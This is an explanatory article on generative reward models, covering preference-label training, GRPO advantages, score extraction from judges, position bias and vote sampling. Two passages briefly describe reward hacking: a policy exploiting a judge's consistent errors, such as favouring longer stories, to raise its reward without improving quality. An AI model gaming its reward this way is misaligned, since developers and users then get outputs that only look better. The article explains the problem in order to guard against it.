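# Generative reward models: how they are trained and how their scores drive reinforcement learning on preference tasks

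## From checkable answers to human preferences

A generative reward model is a language model that judges answers by writing text, often reasoning before it reaches a verdict. Its judgement becomes the reward for training another language model. Developers use such models where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a user asks a chatbot for the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, a line of code can check whether the answer is 10,000, but no code can check a short story about a lighthouse keeper this way. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, needs a numerical reward for both tasks, because the reward defines the model's goal.

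*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), lists three sources from which a reward can be learned: expert demonstrations, a specified goal state, and preferences between alternatives. For a story, a demonstration shows only one of very many good stories, and nobody can specify the finished story as a goal in advance. Preferences are easier to give, because a reader who could neither write the story nor define a good one can still say which of two is better.

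### Rewards from a checker

When a program can check the final answer, as with the sum, the result of the check can serve as the reward. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent case from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model had to put its answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, often a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. A compiler and a set of prepared tests checked its answers to programming problems. The model also received a reward for keeping its reasoning inside designated tags, but the reasoning itself was not scored. During training, its average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

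The algorithm behind that run, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), goes through four steps for each prompt:

1. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes a group of outputs $o_1, \dots, o_G$. Guo and colleagues used 16.
2. The checker gives each output a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage:

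$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. An update to the weights makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits.

Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, would give ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice of convention affects the estimate. If only one of the four outputs is right, it gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The scale of the reward has no effect either, so a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a right answer would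 give the same advantages.

The limits in step 4 come from the quantity that GRPO maximises:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $o_i$ under the updated policy $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For an output with a positive advantage, raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective only up to $1+\varepsilon$, because beyond that point the clipped term is the smaller one and is constant. For an output with a negative advantage, lowering $\rho_i$ stops helping at $1-\varepsilon$. The last term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Guo and colleagues found that a narrow clipping range cut off the learning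 signal for many tokens (the word pieces a model generates), while a wide one could make training unstable. In one stage they set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so that only an elevenfold rise in probability would trigger clipping.

The four steps don't require the rewards to be correct or to come from a program. GRPO works with any numerical rewards, so it can also be applied to stories.

Training on maths and code is unlikely to make that step unnecessary, because in *DeepSeek-R1* the improvement spread very little to other tasks. The training stage that concentrated on reasoning raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 50.1 to 55.8 but lowered its score on ArenaHard from 77.0 to 73.2. In both benchmarks, a language model compares chatbots' answers to open-ended requests. Developers have also put great effort into making more tasks checkable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses no new algorithm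 in this phase of training and credits essentially all of the gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of the tasks. But readers still have to judge whether one story is better than another.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks which of them somebody preferred. To get from such labels to a number for each answer, researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An answer of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ may be any number, positive or negative, turns this into

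$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores counts. The function that turns this gap into a probability is the logistic function, written $\sigma$ for short. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training loss from here by maximum likelihood: choose the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

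$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is two points behind. The steepness of the loss equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. Training therefore adjusts the weights strongly for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, and very little for a pair that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

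A scalar reward model is a language model trained with this loss. It has a small added output layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number for the whole answer, and it writes no text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this number replaces the checker's result. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as GRPO uses the scores to update the policy. GRPO works well with Bradley–Terry scores because both depend only on how answers to the same prompt score relative to each other. Bradley–Terry training leaves the overall level of a prompt's scores undetermined, and GRPO removes that level when it subtracts the group's mean.

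*DeepSeek-R1* contains an example of the whole procedure, except that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences for its helpfulness model instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 compared two answers to each prompt four times, in random order, to counter position bias (a change of verdict caused only by the order of the answers). The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner and trained a scalar reward model on them. In the final stage of training, which used this model's rewards, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and the ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3. Part of this improvement may be a better fit to ArenaHard's style of judging, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. The team also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises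 its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

Most of these parts existed before they were combined. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, and researchers brought it into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. By the time of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fitting it to raters' choices was the common way to train language models for tasks such as summaries and poems. The earlier standard algorithm trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid the need for this network, and noted that group-relative advantages suit reward models trained on comparisons. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024) named RLVR. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave a reward of 10 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Adding a reward model's scores seemed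 mostly to add noise.

### A judge that writes

The network inside a scalar reward model could write a page of criticism about the lighthouse story, but the added output layer doesn't use that ability. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that training toward a single number uses little of what a language model knows and misses the benefit of extra computation when judging, which has helped so much in mathematics. A scalar model makes one pass over an answer whether the comparison is obvious or very close.

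A generative reward model, or judge for short, can still generate text. It reads a prompt with either one answer (pointwise judging) or two answers side by side (pairwise judging), then writes a rationale that ends in a verdict. A program extracts a score or a choice from the verdict. The judge can write a longer rationale for a hard case, and several rationales for the same case can be sampled and pooled.

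It is unclear how much this approach helps. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, generative judges have tended to score lower than scalar models on benchmarks for reward models. Feng and colleagues found that judges trained with the usual reinforcement learning methods were often unstable and frequently worse than a plain Bradley–Terry model. Developers have adopted generative judges anyway. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models entirely with a generative one guided by rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.

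*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the real problem with scalar rewards is that they combine helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style into one number. This loses how those qualities trade off, and no set of scores can express a circular preference, in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Having the judge write a rationale doesn't solve this on its own, because if the judge ends with a score such as "7 out of 10", the policy receives only that number, even though the rationale may have weighed all four qualities.

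### Two training loops

Reinforcement learning enters the story twice, and the two uses are easy to confuse because the same algorithm can serve in both.

In one loop, the model being trained is the judge. It receives a preference pair, say two lighthouse stories of which a reader preferred A, and writes several judgements of it. Each judgement earns 1 if its verdict agrees with the reader's label and 0 otherwise. A pointwise judge writes about each story separately and earns 1 if it gives the preferred story the higher score. If the first and last of four judgements agree with the label, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. These are the same values as for the sum, with the label replacing 10,000 as the correct answer.

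The other loop trains the policy, without labels from readers. The policy writes four new stories, and the judge scores them 7, 4, 5 and 8. Subtracting the mean of 6 from each score and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.58 gives advantages of +0.63, −1.26, −0.63 and +1.26. The judge's weights usually stay fixed during this loop.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) first uses RLVR to train a judge to apply a rubric, with the median score of several stronger models as the answer to match, and then uses the judge to reward a policy. It does not score the judge's free-form reasoning, just as *DeepSeek-R1* did not score the policy's. Unlike methods that keep the judge fixed, *DeepSeek-V4* trains one network as both policy and judge, improving both abilities together. DeepSeek reports robust scoring from few human annotations, but its description of the method gives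 no figures for this.

The judge's loop treats a preference label as a correct answer, but the label records only which of two stories one person preferred, and both may be bad. Most reward models assume, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains, that some share of the population prefers A and that a single annotator's label is a random draw from that population. If the share is 70%, three labels in ten will be for B even if nobody makes a mistake, and a flawless judge will agree with the labels only 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss preserves this split, because it is lowest when the model puts the chance of A at 0.7, a score gap of 0.85. The 0-or-1 reward is highest when the judge picks A every time, so its verdicts no longer reflect the split. Feng and colleagues criticise this practice for treating relative judgements as absolute correctness and ignoring their probabilistic structure.

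Real labels mix such differences of taste with plain errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats the errors as noise to fix and the differences as signal to keep. Better instructions remove some of the noise. When annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set of questions about images, were told to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors, the share of their comparisons that did not conflict rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The remaining conflicts may be harder to remove, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes from its own annotation effort that some preferences are ill-defined even under a structured protocol.

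Estimates of total label noise vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error finder over five public datasets and flagged between 1.44% of the labels (PKU-SafeRLHF) and 47.77% (SHP). The high figures may include labels that are correct. Preference labels are relative, but Pan and colleagues model answers one at a time, so an answer that won only because its rival was worse can look mislabelled.

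When a judge's scores are used to train a policy, the danger is that the policy will exploit the judge's errors. Suppose the judge gives long stories half a point too much. If it is used once, to pick the best of ten stories, the error affects only that choice. In training, the longer stories in every group score slightly too high relative to the group's mean, so each update makes long stories slightly more probable, and the effect accumulates over thousands of updates. A consistent error in the reward is enough to cause this, even without any intention to cheat. Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of their maths and code training for this reason, and they think dependable ones are hard to build for writing. The penalty for drifting from the reference model slows the process down. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, which *DeepSeekMath* tried, can correct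 some errors as they appear, but it takes a good deal of computation and complicates the training.

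## How a generative reward model produces a score

A judge writes text, but GRPO needs a number for every answer. The methods for getting that number differ in how much of the judge's uncertainty they keep. For each token it writes, a language model first assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but only the selected token appears in the text. A program can compute the score from the finished text or from the probabilities at the point where the judge gives its verdict. The table applies five common methods to the lighthouse story, with invented numbers.

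| Method | What the judge reads | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | One story | "Score: 7", which a program turns into 7 |
| Expected score | One story | 7.1, from the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 |
| Probability of "Yes" | One story and the question "Is this response good?" | 0.82 |
| Pairwise verdict | Two stories | "A is better", which counts as a win for A |
| Probability of the preferred-answer token | Two stories | 0.76 for A |

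### Written scores and expected scores

The simplest method is to ask the model for a score in a fixed format and extract it with a program. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, gives the example "The score of this response is 3 out of 5". This works with any model that can follow the format, even one that doesn't reveal its token probabilities. It fails if the model departs from the format, but a more common problem is that whole-number scores are coarse, so answers often tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score answers from 1 to 9 and took the most likely digit each time. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. A scale from 1 to 99 still left many ties, in 20% of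 pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Ties waste training data, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every story gets a 7.

When a judge gives decimal scores, its confidence is hard to read because a language model writes "3.8" as three tokens ("3", "." and "8"). *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability of the first "3" covers 3.1 and 3.9 as well as 3.8, and that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may split "3.85" in different ways. Rounding to whole numbers avoids the problem but hides real differences, since 3.6 and 4.4 both become 4.

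The expected score keeps the written output to one digit but uses the probabilities of all the digits the judge could have written:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_k k\,P(k)$$

Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the digits 6, 7 and 8. The expected score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1, while the most likely digit is 7. For a slightly weaker story the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely digit is still 7, but the expected score drops to 6.7. Ji and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the allowed digits so that they add up to one, which removes any probability that went to spaces or punctuation. The program must also read the probabilities at the position of the score digit, because the probabilities one token later are for a comma or the name of the next field.

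Finer scores matter most when the answers in a group are close. Suppose four stories all have 7 as their most likely digit, but their expected scores are 7.1, 6.7, 7.0 and 6.8. The mean is 6.9 and the standard deviation 0.16, so the advantages are +1.26, −1.26, +0.63 and −0.63, whereas four scores of 7 would give advantages of zero and teach the policy nothing. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this spread of 0.4 points produces advantages as large as the spread of 4 points did for the stories that scored 7, 4, 5 and 8. If the small differences are noise, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on large differences in quality.

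Differences in expected score seem to be more than noise. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the expected score identified preferred answers more accurately than the most likely digit in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and test sets. When a model's most likely digits for two answers tied, its expected scores favoured the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, well above the 50% expected by chance.

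Ji and colleagues also train the expected score directly, by adding a penalty for its squared difference from an expert's decimal score. Their judge rates steps in formal mathematical proofs, and experts scored about 1,800 examples to train it. Preference pairs have no such target score, because the label only identifies the winner.

### The probability of "Yes"

A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, with the probability of "Yes" serving as the score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used this method mainly for mathematics in *Generative Verifiers*. Their prompt contains a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They trained the judge by ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. The probability carries more information than the word alone, because a "Yes" with probability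 0.55 and a "Yes" with probability 0.99 look the same in the text.

In another version, the judge writes a rationale before it answers. Zhang and colleagues sample 32 rationales for each solution and average the probability of "Yes" across them. They call this majority voting, although no votes are counted. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, but the solution includes the cost of only one. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999, while the judge's average was 0.0015. When the judge picked the best of several solutions to each problem, the share of grade-school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

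These tasks have right answers, so the probability of "Yes" can estimate whether a response is correct. It is less clear what "Is this response good?" should mean for a lighthouse story. A preference label doesn't settle this, because the losing story may also be good. A judge could reasonably give "Yes" a probability close to 1 for every competent story, which would leave only tiny score differences for GRPO to use.

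Critique-out-Loud, which Ankner and colleagues published in the same month, August 2024, combines the two kinds of reward model. The model writes a critique of an answer, and an added output layer like that of a scalar model then uses the critique to produce the score. This gives a continuous number without parsing, but sampling more critiques helps little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, rebuilt the method on a 27-billion-parameter model. Averaging eight samples raised its overall benchmark score only from 68.5 to 68.8. The scores the model assigned barely changed between samples, even though the critiques varied a lot.

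### Comparing two answers

Pairwise judging fits preference data more directly, because the judge sees the same two answers as the annotator did. In GenRM, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative Reward Models*, the judge names the better answer with a single token. The probability of the token for answer $y$, written $p$, estimates the chance that $y$ beats its rival $y'$. The Bradley–Terry model then converts this chance into a gap between scores:

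$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 0.5 means no gap between the two responses' scores, and 0.75 means a gap of about 1.1. GenRM doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model and can represent preferences that no set of scores would fit.

GenRM trained without rationales matched a Bradley–Terry model on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with both at about 73–74% accuracy. Mahan and colleagues report that their generative judges did much better than the Bradley–Terry models on unfamiliar data. When they trained the version with rationales only to imitate rationales that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy was 67.4%, no better than before training. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when the judge learned from the contrast between successful and unsuccessful rationales.

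*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Con-J, which uses the same kind of contrast between correct and incorrect judgements. The judge writes a structured record with two fields, the rationale and the better answer, and a program reads only the second. To build the training data, the team samples eight judgements for each preference pair and sorts them by whether they agree with the label. Because all eight may favour the same answer, the team also prompts the judge with a correct hint and an incorrect one to get a judgement of each kind. Training then makes the correct judgement more probable relative to the incorrect one. On creative tasks such as poems and headlines, Con-J agreed with human labels 72.4% of the time, against 69.4% for a scalar model trained on the same pairs and 55.6% for GPT-4o. On maths and code, its lead over the scalar model was less than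 one point.

A written pairwise verdict gives the policy no measure of how much better the winning answer was. It also requires a second answer, which in policy training may be a reference answer or another answer from the same group.

Pairwise judging is also subject to position bias. Suppose a judge gives story A a 0.90 chance of being better when A comes first, but only 0.45 when A comes second. Counting only the verdicts gives a tie, because A wins once and loses once. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.675, so A wins. Judging both orders and averaging is common practice, but it doubles the number of judgments and can't recover a preference if the judge's probabilities depend only on the order, since the average is then 0.5 for every pair.

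Scoring each answer alone avoids this bias, but the judge can't compare the answers. The better method seems to depend on how strong the judge is. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did best with separate scores, at 79.3%.

### Why a rationale makes the probabilities collapse

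Token probabilities are most useful when they reflect the judge's uncertainty, but they tend to move close to 0 or 1 once the judge has written a rationale, because each token depends on the text before it. If the rationale concludes that story A is better paced and more moving, "A" is almost the only verdict consistent with it, even if the comparison was close at the start.

The doubt has moved from the verdict to the rationale. Averaged over all the rationales $z$ that the judge might write, the probability of choosing A is

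$$P(A) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(A \mid z)$$

Suppose 70% of the possible rationales favour A and the rest favour B. The probability of "A" is 0.99 after a rationale for A and 0.01 after one for B. The average, about 0.70, reflects the judge's uncertainty fairly well, but any single run returns 0.99 or 0.01. Zhang and colleagues therefore average over 32 rationales. In one of their examples, a judgement ended in "No", but the average probability of "Yes" across the set it came from was 0.438.

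Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of the judge's probabilities with and without a rationale. When GPT-4o scored answers separately on RewardBench, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 if it wrote a rationale first. When it chose between two answers, the spread fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so the probabilities gave almost no information beyond the verdict.

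Leaving out the rationale keeps the spread but can lower accuracy. Without a rationale, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's expected scores on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3%. But when Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, chose between two answers on another test set, its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Mahan and colleagues also found that rationales raised an untrained judge's accuracy on this kind of choice from 52.25% to 67.75%. Small judges seem to need the rationale when they compare answers directly, but not when they score answers one at a time.

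The collapse may help explain why good judges have given disappointing results in policy training. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO. The reward was the probability that the judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. Their generative judge was clearly better than a scalar model at ranking answers on fixed test sets, but the resulting policies differed much less. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the policy scored 30.5 on AlpacaEval 2 with the scalar model, 31.4 with token probabilities after a rationale and 32.4 with token probabilities alone. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the scores were 33.2, 35.8 and 35.1 in the same order, so dropping the rationale didn't reliably help.

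*RRC* also points out that, even without the collapse, the probability would measure the judge's confidence, which can differ from the size of the gap in quality. If two lighthouse stories are identical except for one spelling mistake, a judge can be almost certain which is better, although the difference is trivial. The paper therefore builds rewards from many comparisons instead of from token probabilities.

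### GRAM and label smoothing

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that is given a prompt and two answers and immediately predicts "A" or "B", without writing a rationale. To score a new answer, a model first generates a reference answer to compare it with. The judge is run on the pair in both orders, and the reward is the average probability of the token for the new answer.

GRAM's training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to generate pairs of answers to a prompt. This stage needs no preference labels, so it can use far more data. In the second, the model learns to predict the preferred answer, with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct token slightly below 1. With a smoothing factor of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the target is 0.9 for the correct token and 0.1 for the other.

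This small change connects GRAM to the Bradley–Terry model. Let $d$ be the gap between the raw scores that the network gives to the correct and the incorrect token before turning them into probabilities. The probability of the correct token is then $\sigma(d)$, and because $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$, the smoothed loss becomes

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-d) = -\log\sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

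The first term on the right is the Bradley–Terry loss, where $d$ is the gap between the two answers' scores. The second penalizes large gaps. Without this penalty, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so training pushes the probability towards 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the probability is 0.9. Label smoothing counteracts overconfidence caused by training, but it wouldn't stop a rationale from determining the verdict before the model generates it.

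On RewardBench, GRAM scored 85.1%, compared with 80.0% for a plain generative judge and 74.1% for a scalar model. All three were built on the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained on the same preference data. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the plain generative judge scored 66.8%, below the scalar model's 69.3%, so its advantage was in handling unfamiliar data. The paper calls label smoothing critical, but adding it to the plain judge raised the RewardBench score only from 80.0% to 80.7%. Most of GRAM's improvement over the plain judge must therefore come from the first stage, or from combining that stage with label smoothing.

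### Judging with a reference answer

Probabilities have also proved useful when the judge can see a correct answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended RLVR to exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics, with free-form answers written by experts. Simple programs grade these answers poorly, because a correct response may be worded quite differently from the expert's. The judge reads the question, the last step of the policy's response and the expert's answer, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch, without a rationale.

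The judge outputs 0 or 1, and the binary reward is that number. The soft reward is the probability of 1 if the judge outputs 1, or one minus the probability of 0 if it outputs 0. Both soft-reward formulas give the same value when the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to 1. A doubtful match might earn a soft reward of 0.6 instead of a binary reward of 1.

The effect of soft rewards depended on the task and the training algorithm. Su and colleagues tested three algorithms related to GRPO with their own 7-billion-parameter judge. On the multi-subject questions, soft rewards raised the policy's accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with REINFORCE and from 28.1% to 30.0% with RLOO, but made almost no difference with REINFORCE++ (29.1% and 29.0%). On maths questions, they didn't help with any of the three. Su and colleagues explain that matching a maths answer is easy, so the judge is nearly certain every time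 and the soft reward is almost binary.

Giving the judge a reference answer can matter far more than how its score is read. On a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, the judge built by Liu and colleagues picked the correct response 59.8% of the time without the right answer and 91.6% of the time with it. The lighthouse story has no right answer to give the judge.

### Sampling several judgements

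If one judgement is unreliable, a developer can sample several and combine them. Suppose five judgements of a pair are independent and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

With more votes, the accuracy would approach 100% if the errors were independent, but the judgements come from the same model reading the same answers, so they share errors. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the worse story in those pairs is longer and the judge favours longer ones. Its average accuracy is still 70%. A majority of five is now right about 94% of the time on the first group and 16% on the second, or 79% overall. More votes add little. The total peaks at nearly 81% and then falls back towards 80%, because voting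 reduces random errors but makes the wrong verdict more likely on pairs the judge usually gets wrong.

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu and colleagues built, combines sampling with written scores. They trained it with GRPO to give the preferred answer the highest score. To score a set of answers, it goes through these steps:

1. The judge reads the prompt and all the answers together, in shuffled order to counter position bias.
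2. It writes principles for this particular prompt. For a lighthouse story, these might be atmosphere, plot and originality.
3. It writes a critique of the answers based on these principles and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
4. A program extracts the scores from the text.
5. The judge repeats the process up to 32 times, with some randomness, so that the principles and critiques differ from sample to sample.
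6. A second reward model, called the meta reward model, rates each of these judgements, and only the better-rated half counts.
7. The program adds up each answer's scores over the remaining judgements.

The simpler version leaves out step 6 and adds up all the scores. If three judgements give story A scores of 7, 8 and 6 and story B scores of 7, 6 and 7, A wins 21 to 20. The sum of 32 scores can take any whole value from 32 to 320, so sampling also makes the scores finer without using token probabilities.

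Without the principles, the judge's average score over four test sets fell from 69.9 to 67.5. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o judged no better with principles it wrote for itself, but it did improve when using only those that had led to correct judgements. This suggested that judges have to learn to write good principles.

The meta reward model is a scalar model. Liu and colleagues trained it on judgements with known outcomes to predict whether a set of principles and critiques had led to the right ranking. The table gives the overall scores with and without it.

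| Judgements sampled | Sum of all scores | Sum after selection by the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

If the judgements were independent, a majority of about 30 votes, each right 68% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek-GRM adds up scores instead of counting votes and some of the tests involve more than two answers. Still, the actual rise from 67.9 to 71.0 falls so far short of 98 that the samples must share most of their errors. Going from 8 samples to 32 added only 0.4 points. *RRC* also found diminishing returns from extra votes when it used them to produce rewards for a policy.

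Selection helps because the meta reward model can reject a bad judgement even when most samples share it. When Liu and colleagues kept only the best-rated judgement out of 32, the overall score was 71.5, slightly better than summing all 32. Keeping 8 gave 72.7, nearly as good as keeping 16.

Part of the gain from sampling many judgements only offsets the loss from sampling randomly. When the judge always picks the most likely next token, one judgement scores 69.9, two points more than a single random sample. Sampling 32 judgements adds 1.1 points to that score, or 2.9 with the meta reward model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative judges are much less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. Sampling in parallel keeps the delay small for around eight judgements, but generating all eight still takes more compute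 than generating one.

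## Training the judge with preference labels as correct answers

Sampling more judgements can't remove errors that all of them share, so developers also train the judge. They usually use RLVR, with the preference label in place of the known answer. The judge writes a group of judgements, often eight, for each preference pair. Each judgement gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the judge's weights.

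The rationale is not rated separately, and GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a judgement, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct verdict. If the label is A, training raises the judge's overall probability of choosing A, $\sum_z P(z)\,P(A \mid z)$, where $z$ is a rationale. A finished rationale nearly determines the verdict, so most of this increase has to come from changes in $P(z)$, which means the judge starts to write different rationales.

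Some teams give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict. With standard GRPO this changes nothing, because the advantages come out the same.

### J1: starting from a chat model

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the recipe directly to two of Meta's chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its 22,000 preference pairs contain no human labels. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a language model wrote a distorted version of each request, and its answer to that version became the rejected answer. If the user wanted a story about a lighthouse keeper, the rejected story might be about a ship's captain. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected answer was a wrong solution. Such labels are cheap to produce and mostly unambiguous, but they teach the judge to notice when an answer misses the request, which is a different skill from telling which of two good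 stories readers will prefer.

To counter position bias, the team put both orderings of each answer pair into the same training batch. They also tried a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer averages 0.5 under the ordinary reward and 0 under the strict one.

J1 also has a pointwise version, which scores each answer from 0 to 10 and receives a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scores higher. This trains a pointwise judge without human scores. However, scores of 9 and 2 receive the same reward as 6 and 5, so the judge never learns how far apart the two scores should be. And if the judge gives the preferred answer a sensible 7 but overrates the other at 8, neither judgement is rewarded.

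The main test was Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines about 10,000 human choices between chatbot answers with about 13,000 pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers. Training raised the pairwise 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.8% to 69.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from the checkable pairs, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%, compared with 65.9% to 66.3% on the human choices. The synthetic labels may be the reason for this difference, although the 8-billion-parameter judge gained about four points on each part.

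An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, used the same pairs but learned from fixed sets of good and bad judgements rather than ones it wrote during training. It scored 67.9% at the larger size and 54.1% at the smaller, while J1 scored 69.6% and 59.8%. Learning from judgements written during training seems to help, especially in a small model.

### Learning from a stronger model first

Other teams first have the judge imitate rationales from a stronger model, a step known as distillation. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) added this step because reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out the full reasoning ability of their Qwen-2.5-Instruct models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. They showed OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a pair of answers and its label, and asked for a rationale that justified the preferred answer. They trained the judge to imitate about 8,700 of these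 rationales, then trained it using GRPO with rewards of +1 and −1 on a cleaned subset of 80,000 general preference pairs, plus 8,000 pairs about code and 10,000 about maths.

RM-R1's judge first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For a chat request, it writes a rubric, assigns and explains a weight for each criterion, and uses the rubric to compare the answers. For the lighthouse story, it might give most of the weight to atmosphere and plot. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. The reward depends only on the final choice, so a bad rubric lowers the reward only when it leads to the wrong choice.

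*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes a simpler approach and lists the criteria in its prompt, including accuracy, helpfulness and level of detail. The prompt also includes a warning against favouring an answer for its position or length. The judge, built on the Qwen2 architecture, accepts exactly two answers at a time, which leaves more of its output for reasoning.

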